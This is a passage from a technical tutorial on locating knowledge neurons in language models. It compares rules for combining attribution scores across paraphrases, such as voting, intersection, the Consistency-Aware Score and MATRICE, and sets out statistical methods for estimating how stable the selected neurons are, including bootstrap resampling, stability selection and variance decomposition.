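- The number of prompts per fact and the number of neurons selected per prompt. If the selection uses a threshold, the range of set sizes is needed too.
- The overlap expected from random selection, and the overlap between prompts for different facts of the same relation.
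- Separate averages for pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly, one correctly and neither correctly. If agreement is high only in the first group, wrong answers account for much of the inconsistency.
- Separate averages for pairs that differ mainly in vocabulary and pairs that differ in syntax.
- The number of prompts that select each neuron.

In the earlier example with nine prompts, the last item would show two neurons selected nine times and 27 selected once. With random selection from a pool of 20, most neurons would be selected between one and four times. Two facts can have the same mean Jaccard index but very different selection counts.

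It's also worth comparing the scores before any selection. Spearman's rank correlation does this by ranking the neurons on each prompt and comparing the ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between neuron i's two ranks and n is the number of neurons. A value of 1 means that the order is identical, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. If the correlation is high but the Jaccard index is low, the prompts probably give similar scores and the threshold is exaggerating small differences.

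The correlation over all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3 8B isn't very informative, because most scores are close to zero and their order is largely noise. Restricting it to neurons that score highly on at least one of the two prompts would make unrelated scores look negatively correlated, because most of the chosen neurons would be high on one prompt and low on the other. A researcher can avoid this by using the fact's other paraphrases to choose, say, the top 200 neurons, and computing the correlation for those neurons on the two prompts being compared.

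## Combining the scores from several paraphrases

Each paraphrase produces its own list of scores, so a researcher who wants one set of neurons for the fact has to merge the lists. The main studies do this by counting how many prompts select each neuron, taking the intersection or union of the neuron sets, or averaging the scores and subtracting a penalty for variation. These rules can select different neurons even in a small example, such as the table's invented scores for five neurons on four prompts. The model answers the first three prompts correctly and q4 wrongly, so every score on q4 is very small.

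| Neuron | q1 | q2 | q3 | q4 (wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0010 |
| D | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0012 |

### Voting

Dai and colleagues keep a neuron only if, on more than a set share of the prompts, it passes the threshold of 0.2 times the highest score. They start with a share of 70% and adjust it for each relation in steps of five percentage points.

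In the example, the threshold on q1 is 0.04, which A, C and D pass. A and B pass on q2, and A and C pass on q3. On q4 the threshold is only 0.00024, so C and E pass. A and C therefore have three votes out of four, or 75%, and both are kept if the cutoff is 70% of the votes. Without q4, A has three votes out of three but C has two out of three, or 67%, so only A is kept. C's place in the result depends on q4, where its score was a hundredth of its score on q1.

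The voting share gives only coarse control when there are few prompts. With four prompts, raising it from 70% to 75% increases the requirement from three votes to all four. With nine prompts, the same change has no effect because both shares require seven votes.

Dai and colleagues adjust the share of paraphrases in which a neuron must score highly so that two to five neurons remain per fact. Even a poor scoring method therefore produces a small set. Scoring neurons by activation alone gave 3.96 neurons per fact, and integrated gradients gave 4.13. The required share can also differ between relations, so neurons for one relation may have met a stricter requirement than neurons for another.

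### Intersection and union

The strictest form of voting is the intersection, which keeps only the neurons that every prompt selects. In AMIG, Chen and colleagues apply it across languages, with one prompt in each. The threshold for language k is

Tₖ = τₖ · (highest score in language k)

where τₖ is a fraction that the researcher sets for each language, because scores differ in size between languages. The neurons above Tₖ form the set Nₖ, and the final result is N₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ … ∩ N_K.

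Taking an intersection compounds the search's misses. Suppose a neuron contributes in every language, but the search detects it only 80% of the time, independently in each one. The neuron would appear in the intersection of two languages 64% of the time and in the intersection of seven 21% of the time. At the same detection rate, it would appear in the intersection of nine paraphrases 13% of the time, but in at least seven of the nine 74% of the time.

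A union has the opposite fault of including too many neurons. A neuron that passes the threshold by accident on 5% of prompts has a 37% chance of entering the union of nine sets. The union also grows with every added prompt, and editing that many neurons damages the model. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen and colleagues used the union to erase facts with low set agreement from Llama 3 8B, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled.

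The same study compared these rules. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues took the neurons found with the fact's other paraphrases and combined them by union, by intersection, or by keeping those that appeared more than once. They then suppressed or amplified each combined set and measured the change in the answer's probability on the original prompt. For facts with low set agreement, all three sets had much less effect than the prompt's own neurons. The intersection had the least, partly because it may contain one neuron or none. For facts with higher agreement, the gap was smaller.

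### Subtracting a penalty for variation

Voting and set operations discard the size of the scores as soon as a neuron has passed or failed the threshold. Chen and colleagues proposed a rule that uses the scores themselves, the Consistency-Aware Score (CAS). For one neuron with scores a₁, …, aₖ on k prompts,

CAS = β₁μ − β₂σ

μ = (1/k) Σ aᵢ

σ = √[(1/k) Σ (aᵢ − μ)²]

so a neuron does well if its mean score μ is high and its standard deviation σ is low. They set β₁ to 0.7 and β₂ to 0.3, and select the neurons whose CAS exceeds 0.3 times the highest CAS. Because this cut-off is relative, only the ratio of the weights matters, and the rule is equivalent to μ − 0.43σ.

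(The paper defines aᵢ as an "activation score". It probably means the attribution score, because elsewhere it also describes localisation methods as computing activation values. With literal activations, the rule would inherit the weakness of Dai and colleagues' baseline.)

Applied to all four prompts in the example, the formula gives these results:

| Neuron | Mean | Standard deviation | CAS | CAS relative to A |
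|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1126 | 0.0739 | 0.0566 | 100% |
| B | 0.0375 | 0.0481 | 0.0118 | 21% |
| C | 0.0503 | 0.0450 | 0.0217 | 38% |
| D | 0.0375 | 0.0650 | 0.0068 | 12% |
| E | 0.0028 | 0.0042 | 0.0007 | 1% |

The cut-off is 30% of A's score, so A and C pass. Leaving out q4 lowers C's relative score only from 38% to 37%, and the selection stays the same. The next table compares this with the other rules.

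| Rule | All four prompts | Without q4 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting at 70% | A, C | A |
| Intersection | None | A |
| Selected more than once | A, C | A, C |
| Union | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D |
| Plain mean, cut-off at 0.3 times the maximum | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Consistency-Aware Score | A, C | A, C |

The comparison with the plain mean isolates the effect of the penalty, which removes B and D, the two neurons that score highly on a single wording. The plain mean is just as stable against the wrong answer, because the raw scores on q4 are too small to matter, so this stability doesn't come from the penalty.

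The standard deviation also mixes variation specific to one neuron with variation shared by all of them. Neuron A ranks first on every correctly answered prompt, yet it has the largest standard deviation of the five neurons, equal to 66% of its mean. Most of this variation comes from the difference between q4 and the other prompts, which affects all neurons whenever the model gives the correct answer little probability. Penalizing the standard deviation of raw scores therefore partly lowers a neuron's score because the model was uncertain.

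### Normalising before averaging

One remedy is to divide each prompt's scores by their sum, so that every prompt has the same total. This works well on the three correctly answered prompts, where A's shares are 43%, 54% and 48%, with a standard deviation of only 9% of their mean.

Including q4 undoes the benefit of normalisation. Its scores add up to only 0.0025, of which C has 40%, E 48% and A 8%. Dividing by this total gives these shares as much weight as those from q1, so C's CAS rises from 38% to 66% of A's, and E's rises from 1% to 15%, overtaking D's. Without q4, normalisation leaves C at 34% of A, so the whole rise comes from q4, which the model answers wrongly.

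The selected set is still A and C, but only by luck. If the cut-off were 0.5 times the highest score instead of 0.3 times, C would be selected using the normalised scores but not the raw ones.

Weighting the prompts solves most of the problem. If q4 has a weight of 0.04 in both the mean and the standard deviation, and the other prompts have a weight of 1, C's normalised score is 36% of A's.

### Combining languages

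Cao and colleagues apply the penalty twice in their method MATRICE, short for "multilingual integrated gradients with uncertainty estimation". They compute the scores with SAIG, which already normalises them within each prompt and layer. For each language, they then combine a neuron's scores on the paraphrases:

s = α₁ · mean − α₂ · standard deviation

This is the same formula as the CAS. It gives the neuron one score per language, s₁, …, s_L. They rescale these scores to lie between 0 and 1, written s̄, and combine them in the same way:

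S = β₁ · mean(s̄) − β₂ · standard deviation(s̄)

Neurons whose S exceeds a fixed fraction of the highest S for the fact count as language-agnostic knowledge neurons.

The rescaling is a problem in the formula as printed, which takes the minimum and maximum over languages, separately for each neuron:

s̄ⱼ = (sⱼ − minₖ sₖ) / (maxₖ sₖ − minₖ sₖ)

Min-max scaling across languages turns a neuron's scores of 0.100, 0.110 and 0.120 into 0, 0.5 and 1. It gives the same result for a neuron with scores of 0.0010, 0.0011 and 0.0012, although that neuron contributes a hundredth as much. With two languages, every neuron whose scores differ gets 0 and 1, so all of these neurons tie. A neuron with equal scores in every language is the ideal case, but scaling its scores requires dividing by zero.

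The pseudocode describes this step as normalising the scores "for each language", so Cao and colleagues may have intended to take the minimum and maximum over all neurons in one language. That would preserve the differences between neurons and put the languages on a common scale. But a language in which the model barely knows the fact would then have as much influence as one in which it knows the fact well, which is the same problem as with q4. Anyone reimplementing MATRICE should check which version the code uses.

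### What the ablation measures

Cao and colleagues tested the two steps by removing them one at a time. One variant used a single prompt per fact and language. The other kept the paraphrases but replaced the language step with an intersection. They suppressed and amplified the neurons each variant found, and expressed the change in the answer's probability as a percentage of the change with the full method. The table gives the average for suppression and amplification.

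| Model | One prompt per fact | Intersection across languages |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 82.5% | 90.5% |
| mGPT | 84.0% | 91.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.5% | 92.5% |

Using several paraphrases strengthened the measured effect and mattered more than the language step in every model. But a single prompt gave more than four-fifths of the full effect, a large share for a procedure whose results Cao and colleagues call highly uncertain.

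The study gives no confidence intervals, so it's unclear how much these percentages would change with other facts or paraphrases. The two variants rank in the same order for all four models and both operations, so the ranking is unlikely to be pure noise. However, these aren't independent tests, because the models were tested on the same facts.

The ablation is also weak evidence about the penalty. Going from several prompts to one removes both the averaging and the penalty, and removing the averaging alone could explain the loss. Replacing the language step with an intersection probably reduces the number of neurons, and suppressing fewer neurons usually has less effect. A direct test would compare the mean minus the standard deviation with the plain mean, using the same paraphrases and number of neurons.

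### When the penalty discards a useful neuron

A fact may have a neuron that matters only for some wordings. Suppose a neuron scores x on a share p of the prompts and zero on the rest. Its mean is px and its standard deviation is x√[p(1 − p)], so

CAS = x · (0.7p − 0.3√[p(1 − p)])

The bracket is negative when p is below about 16%, so a neuron that acts on only one of nine prompts can never qualify, however strongly it acts on that prompt.

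Whether other neurons qualify depends on the neuron with the highest CAS. If that neuron scores x on every prompt, its CAS is 0.7x and the cut-off is 0.21x. A neuron that scores x on only some prompts must then do so on more than 51% of them, or at least five of nine. Under the plain mean with the same relative cut-off, three of nine would be enough. Under CAS, a neuron that acts on only two of nine prompts needs scores of almost 7x on those two.

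If the fact has no steady neuron, the mix of paraphrases affects which neurons the rule keeps. Suppose one group of neurons supports the answer on some wordings and another group supports it on the rest, always with the same score, x. If the nine prompts split five to four, both groups pass. If they split six to three, the smaller group has a CAS of 0.092x, just under the cut-off of 0.098x, and the rule discards it. The rule can't distinguish a group that the model rarely uses from one that the researcher's paraphrases happened to trigger rarely.

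This is a reason to look for groups of prompts before combining their scores. If the neuron sets for a fact fall into two separate groups, as Wu and colleagues' verb-agreement circuits did, combining scores within each group and reporting two sets is more informative than combining all the scores into one set.

### Other ways to reward consistency

Several methods from 2026 reward consistency differently. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to a particular person or place. They divide by the standard deviation instead of subtracting it:

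stability = mean² / (standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Squaring the mean is important. Consider a neuron that scores 0.0009, 0.0010 and 0.0011 on the first three prompts of the example. Its mean divided by its standard deviation is 12, while A's is only 3.7, so a simple ratio prefers the negligible neuron. With the squared mean, A scores 0.55 and the other neuron 0.012.

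Yona and colleagues apply the formula to activations, not attribution scores. Their prompts vary the attribute ("The origin of Donald Trump", "The role of Donald Trump"), so the search finds neurons for a subject rather than for one fact about it. In Qwen2.5 7B, they took the top neuron for each of 200 well-known entities and reversed the sign of its activation. For 131 of the entities, this substantially reduced recall of facts about that entity without destabilising the model. They didn't compare the formula with a plain mean, so the result supports the whole procedure more than the stability score.

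Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *RACE*. Each observation in their method measures how far a neuron's output points in the same direction as its layer's total output. The method ranks neurons by a cautious estimate of the mean observation, the lower end of a one-sided 95% credible interval. The gap between the mean and this lower end shrinks as observations accumulate, because it reflects uncertainty about the mean and not just the spread of the scores.

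They selected neurons for a whole domain, such as code or mathematics, suppressed them, and calculated an index that is higher when performance drops more in the target domain than in others. The table gives the results for feed-forward neurons.

| Ranking rule | Qwen3 4B, code, five neurons per layer | OLMo 3.1 32B, mathematics, 1% of neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the mean | 2.91 | 1.65 |
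| Plain mean | 2.79 | 1.35 |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The cautious estimate, which uses the lower bound, was slightly better than the plain mean on code and clearly better on mathematics, while the simple ratio failed on both. In OLMo, suppressing the neurons chosen by the ratio caused general harm, cutting accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, from 85% to 53%. Suppressing those chosen by the other two rules left accuracy above 80%. However, the ratio did well for attention outputs in the code experiment, with an index of 1.71 against 1.62 for the lower bound.

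These results come from hundreds of problems, with an observation at every generated token, so they don't transfer directly to nine paraphrases of one fact. The default settings wouldn't transfer either, because they are designed for larger scores. With nine prompts, they subtract at least 0.24 from each mean, which is more than any score in the example, so every neuron would end up at zero unless the attribution scores were rescaled first.

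A power mean offers a choice between breadth and strength without estimating a standard deviation. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, released a tool that combines scores over rephrasings of a fact in this way. For non-negative scores, the formula is

M_r = [(1/k) Σ aᵢʳ]^(1/r)

An exponent r of 1 gives the ordinary mean. The "breadth" version uses 1/2 and favours neurons that contribute on many prompts, while the "peak" version uses 2 and favours neurons that contribute strongly on a few. On the first three prompts of the example, neurons B and D both have a mean of 0.05. The breadth version gives B 0.038 and D 0.017, and the peak version gives B 0.070 and D 0.087.

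Unlike the CAS, the breadth version never lowers a neuron's score because of a positive contribution. But Friedman and Song didn't evaluate the tool, and they built it for transcoders, which are trained to replace feed-forward layers and whose features should be easier to interpret than neurons.

### Removing neurons that score highly for every fact

None of the rules so far removes general-purpose neurons like those Balogh found in GPT-2 Small. On average, 7.3 of each prompt's top 20 neurons belonged to a group of 27 that he describes as routing information instead of storing facts, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Such neurons would win most votes and have a high CAS because they are steady. They would also raise the cut-off, which is relative to the highest score, and so exclude neurons that are specific to the fact but less steady.

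Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, deal with this by reducing the scores of neurons that appear for many questions. Their method, QRNCA, adds up a neuron's scores over several prompt templates and divides by the total for all neurons. Because it divides after adding, weak prompts don't gain influence. It then multiplies the result by

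log[number of questions / (number of questions that select the neuron + 1)]

With 552 questions and natural logarithms, QRNCA multiplies a neuron's score by 4.5 if the neuron appears for five questions and by 0.1 if it appears for 500. Finally, it removes any neuron that appears for more than a set percentage of questions.

Chen, Dejl and Toni tested each step on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. They divided the change in the correct answer's probability on related questions by the change on unrelated ones, so a ratio of 1 means the neurons are not specific at all.

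| Version | School subjects: amplify / suppress | Languages: amplify / suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Added scores only | 2.5 / 1.1 | 6.5 / 2.2 |
| With the frequency weight | 2.8 / 1.8 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| With common neurons also removed | 4.4 / 5.6 | 41.2 / 36.0 |

These gains are much larger than those the other studies got from penalizing variation, but the measures differ, and a ratio can become very large when the change on unrelated questions is close to zero. Some of the removed neurons promoted option letters such as "A" and "B", which cloze prompts don't use, so the benefit for cloze prompts may be smaller.

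RACE has a similar filter, which skips neurons that also rank highly on ordinary Wikipedia text. Without it, suppressing ten or more neurons per layer severely damaged the model's output in general.

For a single fact, the most useful comparison is with other facts of the same relation. To study the capital of Ireland, a researcher can take a neuron's average score on the prompts about Ireland and subtract its average on the same templates filled in with France, Spain and other countries. A neuron that helps to name any capital then scores near zero. To find neurons for the relation as well, the researcher should compare with other relations instead.

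### Using wrong answers as a contrast

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, compare the languages in which a model answers a question correctly with those in which it fails, instead of averaging over all versions of the question. They study mixture-of-experts models, which divide each feed-forward layer into many small blocks called experts and use only a few for each token.

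For each question, the method selects experts as follows:

1. Record how much weight the model gives each expert in each language, averaged over all tokens.
2. Exclude the first and last layers, along with experts that rank among the most heavily used for more than 5% of questions.
3. Subtract the expert's average weight for that language over all questions.
4. Use a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares ranks, to check whether the weight tends to be higher when the answer is correct.
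5. Require a minimum difference between the two medians, and keep at most 25 experts.

Across two models and more than 400 questions, deactivating about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts made the model fail on more than 40% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

Applying this to paraphrases and neurons would need some care. With six correctly answered prompts and three wrongly answered ones, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/84, or 0.012. With eight and one, it is 1/9, or 0.11, so no neuron could pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The example has three and one, which raises it to 1/4, or 0.25. There are also far more neurons than experts. Testing all 36,864 neurons in BERT-base at 0.05 could produce about 1,800 false positives, so the minimum difference would have to exclude most of them.

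The choice of score also matters because probability-based scores shrink with the correct answer's probability. With these scores, the test would pick out almost every helpful neuron, whether or not it behaves differently on the wrongly answered prompts. Bandarkar and colleagues avoid this by comparing the weights the model assigns to its experts. A search for neurons could instead use activations or log-probability scores.

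### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends on how the researcher plans to use the neurons. Erasing a fact under every wording requires finding the neurons that act on only some prompts, which the CAS and voting tend to remove. Penalizing those neurons makes sense if the goal is to describe what the wordings have in common, since they are a distraction there.

A reasonable starting point for either purpose is a weighted mean of a neuron's log-probability scores, minus that neuron's mean score on other facts of the same relation. A second ranking that applies the penalty is optional. Listing each neuron's score on every prompt beside the two rankings takes almost no extra work, and it would show that D is strong on q1 and absent on the other prompts, which no combined score can show.

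## Estimating how uncertain the result is

A different set of paraphrases would give a different ranking of neurons, so a ranking needs an estimate of how much it could change. Cao and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean the variation in a neuron's scores across paraphrases. But the word can also mean how precisely the researcher knows the neuron's average score, which requires a different calculation.

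### Spread and standard error

The standard deviation describes how much a neuron's score varies with the wording. Some neurons really do matter more for some wordings than for others, and collecting more paraphrases won't make that variation disappear. The standard error describes how far the average is likely to be from the average over all wordings of the same kind. For n independent paraphrases with scores a₁, …, aₙ and mean μ,

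s = √[Σ (aᵢ − μ)² / (n − 1)]

standard error = s / √n

Neuron A in the previous section scored 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 on the three prompts that the model answered correctly. Its mean score is 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.029. If the standard deviation were the same over 30 prompts, the standard error would fall to 0.009.

The combining rules that subtract a multiple of the standard deviation therefore penalise dependence on wording, however many prompts there are, but don't measure how reliable the average is.

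They also estimate the standard deviation from very few prompts. Both Chen and colleagues and Cao and colleagues divide by n instead of n − 1, which makes the estimate too small on average. The table shows the size of these errors for normally distributed scores.

| Prompts | 95% interval for the mean | Average shortfall when dividing by n | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
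| 3 | μ ± 2.48s | 28% | 0.52s to 6.3s |
| 4 | μ ± 1.59s | 20% | 0.57s to 3.7s |
| 9 | μ ± 0.77s | 9% | 0.68s to 1.9s |
| 30 | μ ± 0.37s | 3% | 0.80s to 1.3s |

With four prompts, as in RML-LAMA's English data, the true standard deviation could be as low as about half the estimate or as high as nearly four times the estimate. The Hungarian data has fewer prompts per fact, so its penalties are too small by a wider margin than the English ones. A neuron can therefore look steadier in Hungarian just because there were fewer prompts.

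### Resampling the paraphrases

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with another sample by drawing new samples from the existing one. For one fact with n paraphrases, the procedure is:

1. Score every neuron on every paraphrase and save the scores. Leave out the held-out paraphrases.
2. Draw n paraphrases at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
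3. Combine the scores of the drawn paraphrases and select neurons, using exactly the same rule as in the main analysis.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. For each neuron, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its combined scores, and its selection share, which is the percentage of runs that select it.

Integrated gradients gives the same scores for the same prompt and settings, so the repeats can reuse the saved scores. If scoring involves anything random, such as a randomly chosen baseline sentence, each repeat needs to rerun step 1 too.

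In the previous section's example, we average each neuron's scores on the three correctly answered prompts and keep the top two neurons. There are only 27 equally likely ways to draw three prompts from these with replacement, so we can calculate the selection shares exactly.

| Neuron | Mean score | Selection share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 100% |
| B | 0.050 | 26% |
| C | 0.067 | 48% |
| D | 0.050 | 26% |
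| E | 0.003 | 0% |

The rule selects A and C on the original sample, but only A's selection is stable, since C drops out in more than half of the resamples.

Resampling can't make up for a very small sample. No resample can give A an average outside the range of its three observed scores, so its bootstrap interval is 0.10 to 0.20. The formula in the first row of the earlier table gives 0.03 to 0.27, which is more realistic for three prompts.

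Rules based on set operations also behave differently on resamples than on the full sample. Nine draws with replacement from nine paraphrases include only 5.9 different ones on average, so an intersection covers fewer distinct sets and tends to keep more neurons, while a union tends to keep fewer. Selection shares are easier to interpret for rules based on an average.

### Circuit discovery as estimation

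The most thorough study of this kind of uncertainty, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025), is about circuits. It treats a circuit as an estimate calculated from a sample of inputs, much as a poll estimates public opinion from a sample of voters. The figures below come from the ICML 2026 version of the paper.

They studied GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 1B and the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. They used the same three kinds of task that Wu and colleagues used to test conductance: range of years, recipient of an object and verb agreement. Their main method was EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a connection's signal were replaced with its signal from a different input.

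Even exact scores vary from one input to another. For GPT-2 Small on the first two tasks, Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection exactly, one input at a time, and the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With gradient-based estimates, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

They then looked for circuits in 100 bootstrap datasets, in newly generated datasets, and in datasets with paraphrased prompts. They didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

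| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of years | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Range of years | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Recipient of an object | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Recipient of an object | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Recipient of an object | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
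| Verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The published averages are 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, but the paraphrase average covers fewer tasks. For the five combinations that all three tests cover, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect scores in the last row are less impressive than they look, because that circuit has only one connection under the standard settings.

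Méloux and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that circuits are more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size from the same source, yet the bootstrap circuits overlap far less than the circuits from new datasets. The circuits' accuracy also differs between the two tests. For Llama 3.2 1B on the recipient task, the circuit's prediction differed from the full model's on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap test, but on only 15% with new datasets. The tests probably used data of different kinds or sizes, which could account for much of the gap.

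Still, an average of 0.80 is high. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites what appears to be the same study as evidence that circuits "change markedly" when researchers paraphrase the prompts, but these later figures don't support so strong a claim. Each circuit is averaged over a whole dataset, so the effects of individual wordings can partly cancel out.

The choice of method also had a large effect. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the range-of-years task in GPT-2 Small by varying the data, scoring method and other settings together. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and about half of those appeared in at least 10% of circuits. Only four appeared in more than 80% according to the list of frequencies, or seven according to the caption of the accompanying plot.

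They recommend reporting the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This threshold is harder to reach with small neuron sets. For example, two different sets of four neurons have an index of at most 0.6, so an average of 0.8 requires at least half of the pairs to be identical.

A search for knowledge neurons can be unstable for the same reasons as a circuit study, because it also averages scores and applies a cut-off. But a circuit study can average over hundreds of inputs, while a fact may have only nine paraphrases. If a neuron's scores have a standard deviation of half their mean, the standard error is 5% of the mean with 100 prompts and 17% with nine. It is not known whether neuron scores vary that much across paraphrases of one fact. Méloux and colleagues measured connections and compared different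 inputs, so their numbers may not apply.

### Templates shared by many facts

Studies usually report averages over thousands of facts, such as mean set agreement for a relation. Those facts share a few templates, so their prompts aren't independent. If the template "[X] is native to [Y]" is confusing, it distorts the scores for every person in the data.

Suppose a researcher averages a score over 500 facts with nine templates each. Templates differ from each other with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 0.06. Treating the 4,500 prompts as independent gives a standard error of

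√[(0.04² + 0.06²) / 4,500] = 0.001

But there are only nine templates, so the correct value is

√[0.04² / 9 + 0.06² / 4,500] = 0.013

which is 12 times larger. Adding more facts would hardly reduce it.

The remedy is to resample whole templates. Each draw includes all of a template's prompts, so a template drawn twice counts twice for every fact. If the conclusion is meant to apply to other facts, the researcher should also resample the facts. For a single fact, every template occurs once, so the simple procedure is enough unless several templates are near-copies. Near-copies should be drawn together.

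An interval reflects only the kinds of wording in the sample. ParaRel consists of short statements, so resampling it can't show whether the result holds for questions, conversations or another language. Paraphrases from one language model may share that model's typical phrasing. Resampling also can't detect a mistake that affects every prompt. If integrated gradients misses a backup neuron each time, that neuron's selection share will be zero in every resample, and the interval will show no uncertainty.

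### Stability selection

Statisticians have used selection shares for a similar problem, choosing a few relevant variables from thousands. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (*Stability Selection*, 2008) repeatedly draw half of the data without replacement, select variables using each half, and keep those whose selection share exceeds a cut-off. They report that 100 draws are enough in practice and that cut-offs between 0.6 and 0.9 give similar results. Nine paraphrases have only 126 subsets of four, so a researcher can run them all.

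Under certain assumptions, the expected number of falsely selected variables is at most

q² / [(2π − 1)p]

where p is the number of variables, q is the average number selected per draw and π is the cut-off. If each draw selects 20 of BERT-base's 36,864 neurons and the cut-off is 0.9, this comes to 0.014, or practically no false selections.

That figure isn't believable for knowledge neurons. The bound assumes that the irrelevant variables are interchangeable, with none more likely than another to be selected by mistake. Balogh's general-purpose neurons break this assumption, because they are selected for almost any prompt.

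Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove this assumption by changing what counts as an error. Their method draws pairs of non-overlapping halves and limits how many variables with a *low selection probability* end up in the final set, whether or not they are relevant. For example, if "low" means that a half-size sample would select a neuron at most 10% of the time, and the cut-off is 0.9, the final set contains on average at most an eighth as many of these neurons as one half-size run does. The guarantee still requires independent paraphrases, and most of it doesn't apply to the bootstrap, although Shah and Samworth found that the bootstrap gives very similar shares. It also covers only repeatability, so a general-purpose neuron with a share of 100% counts as a correct selection.

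Stability selection can also miss useful variables that substitute for one another. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, simulated ten near-copies of an important variable. The selection method tended to pick one of them at random, so each had a low share and many weaker variables ranked above them. Integrated gradients scores neurons separately, so two similar neurons can both score highly. But their shares could still split if different wordings give different neurons the highest scores, or if the selection rule keeps a fixed number of neurons. In the example above, B, C and D are all candidates for second place, and none has a share above 48%.

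Faletto and Bien count how often a run selects at least one member of a group. In the example, the group of B, C and D would score 100%. The researcher has to define the groups without using these runs, for instance by testing on other data which neurons can replace each other, because a group assembled afterwards from neurons that were selected in place of one another will always look stable.

Shares can also measure sensitivity to the researcher's settings. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed, prunes one graph of a model's components in several ways and counts how often each connection survives. The method borrows from stability selection, but Parekh acknowledges that it has no formal limit on errors. It also needs settings that do more than enlarge or shrink the same set. If a researcher varies only the threshold on one prompt's neuron scores, the neurons with a share of 100%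 are just those that pass the strictest threshold. Varying the baseline or the scoring target is more informative.

A connection with a high share doesn't necessarily have a large effect when removed. In a test on 20 prompts with three pruning settings, the rank correlation between share and effect was only 0.29. With three settings, the share can take few values, which may have weakened the correlation.

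### Separating the sources of variation

Unlike selection shares, a crossed design explains why a neuron's score varies, by scoring the same templates on each of several facts. Here are invented scores for one neuron, with the correct capital as the target each time.

| Fact | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| France | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
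| Spain | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The model behind the calculation is

score = overall mean + fact effect + template effect + remainder

For F facts and T templates, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the variance of the fact means (dividing by F − 1) and multiply it by T. This gives M_F = 0.0144.
2. Find the variance of the template means (dividing by T − 1) and multiply it by F. This gives M_T = 0.0021.
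3. For each cell, subtract its fact mean and template mean and add the overall mean. Square the results, add them up and divide by (F − 1)(T − 1). This gives M_R = 0.00075.

The remainder also inflates M_F and M_T, so the estimates correct for it:

variance between facts = (M_F − M_R) / T = 0.00455

variance between templates = (M_T − M_R) / F = 0.00045

variance of the remainder = M_R = 0.00075

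Facts account for 79% of the total, templates for 8% and the remainder for 13%. This neuron mostly distinguishes Ireland from the other countries. A neuron that helps to name any capital would have little variance between facts, and one that responds to grammar would have more between templates. (Estimates from nine scores are very rough, and a negative estimate should be read as zero.)

The remainder includes numerical error and wording effects specific to one fact, such as a template that sounds odd only with Ireland. To check for numerical error, the researcher can rescore some prompts with 200 steps, taking gradients at the middle of each step, and compare the results with the 20-step scores. Repeating the calculation with the same settings wouldn't reveal this error, because the result would be identical.

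The researcher measures the effect of the baseline by scoring every cell with each candidate baseline, such as zero, the neuron's average activation and its activation on a prompt about another country. The researcher chooses these few baselines deliberately, so they aren't a random sample, and showing the ranking under each one makes more sense than combining the differences into a single error figure.

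### Setting a null level

A selection share of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how high a share a neuron unrelated to the fact could reach. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested their method, stability selection, on data where they knew which variables were irrelevant. They shuffled the measurements for all but six of 4,088 genes, which broke any link between the shuffled genes and the outcome. The first four genes the method selected were all among the six they had not shuffled.

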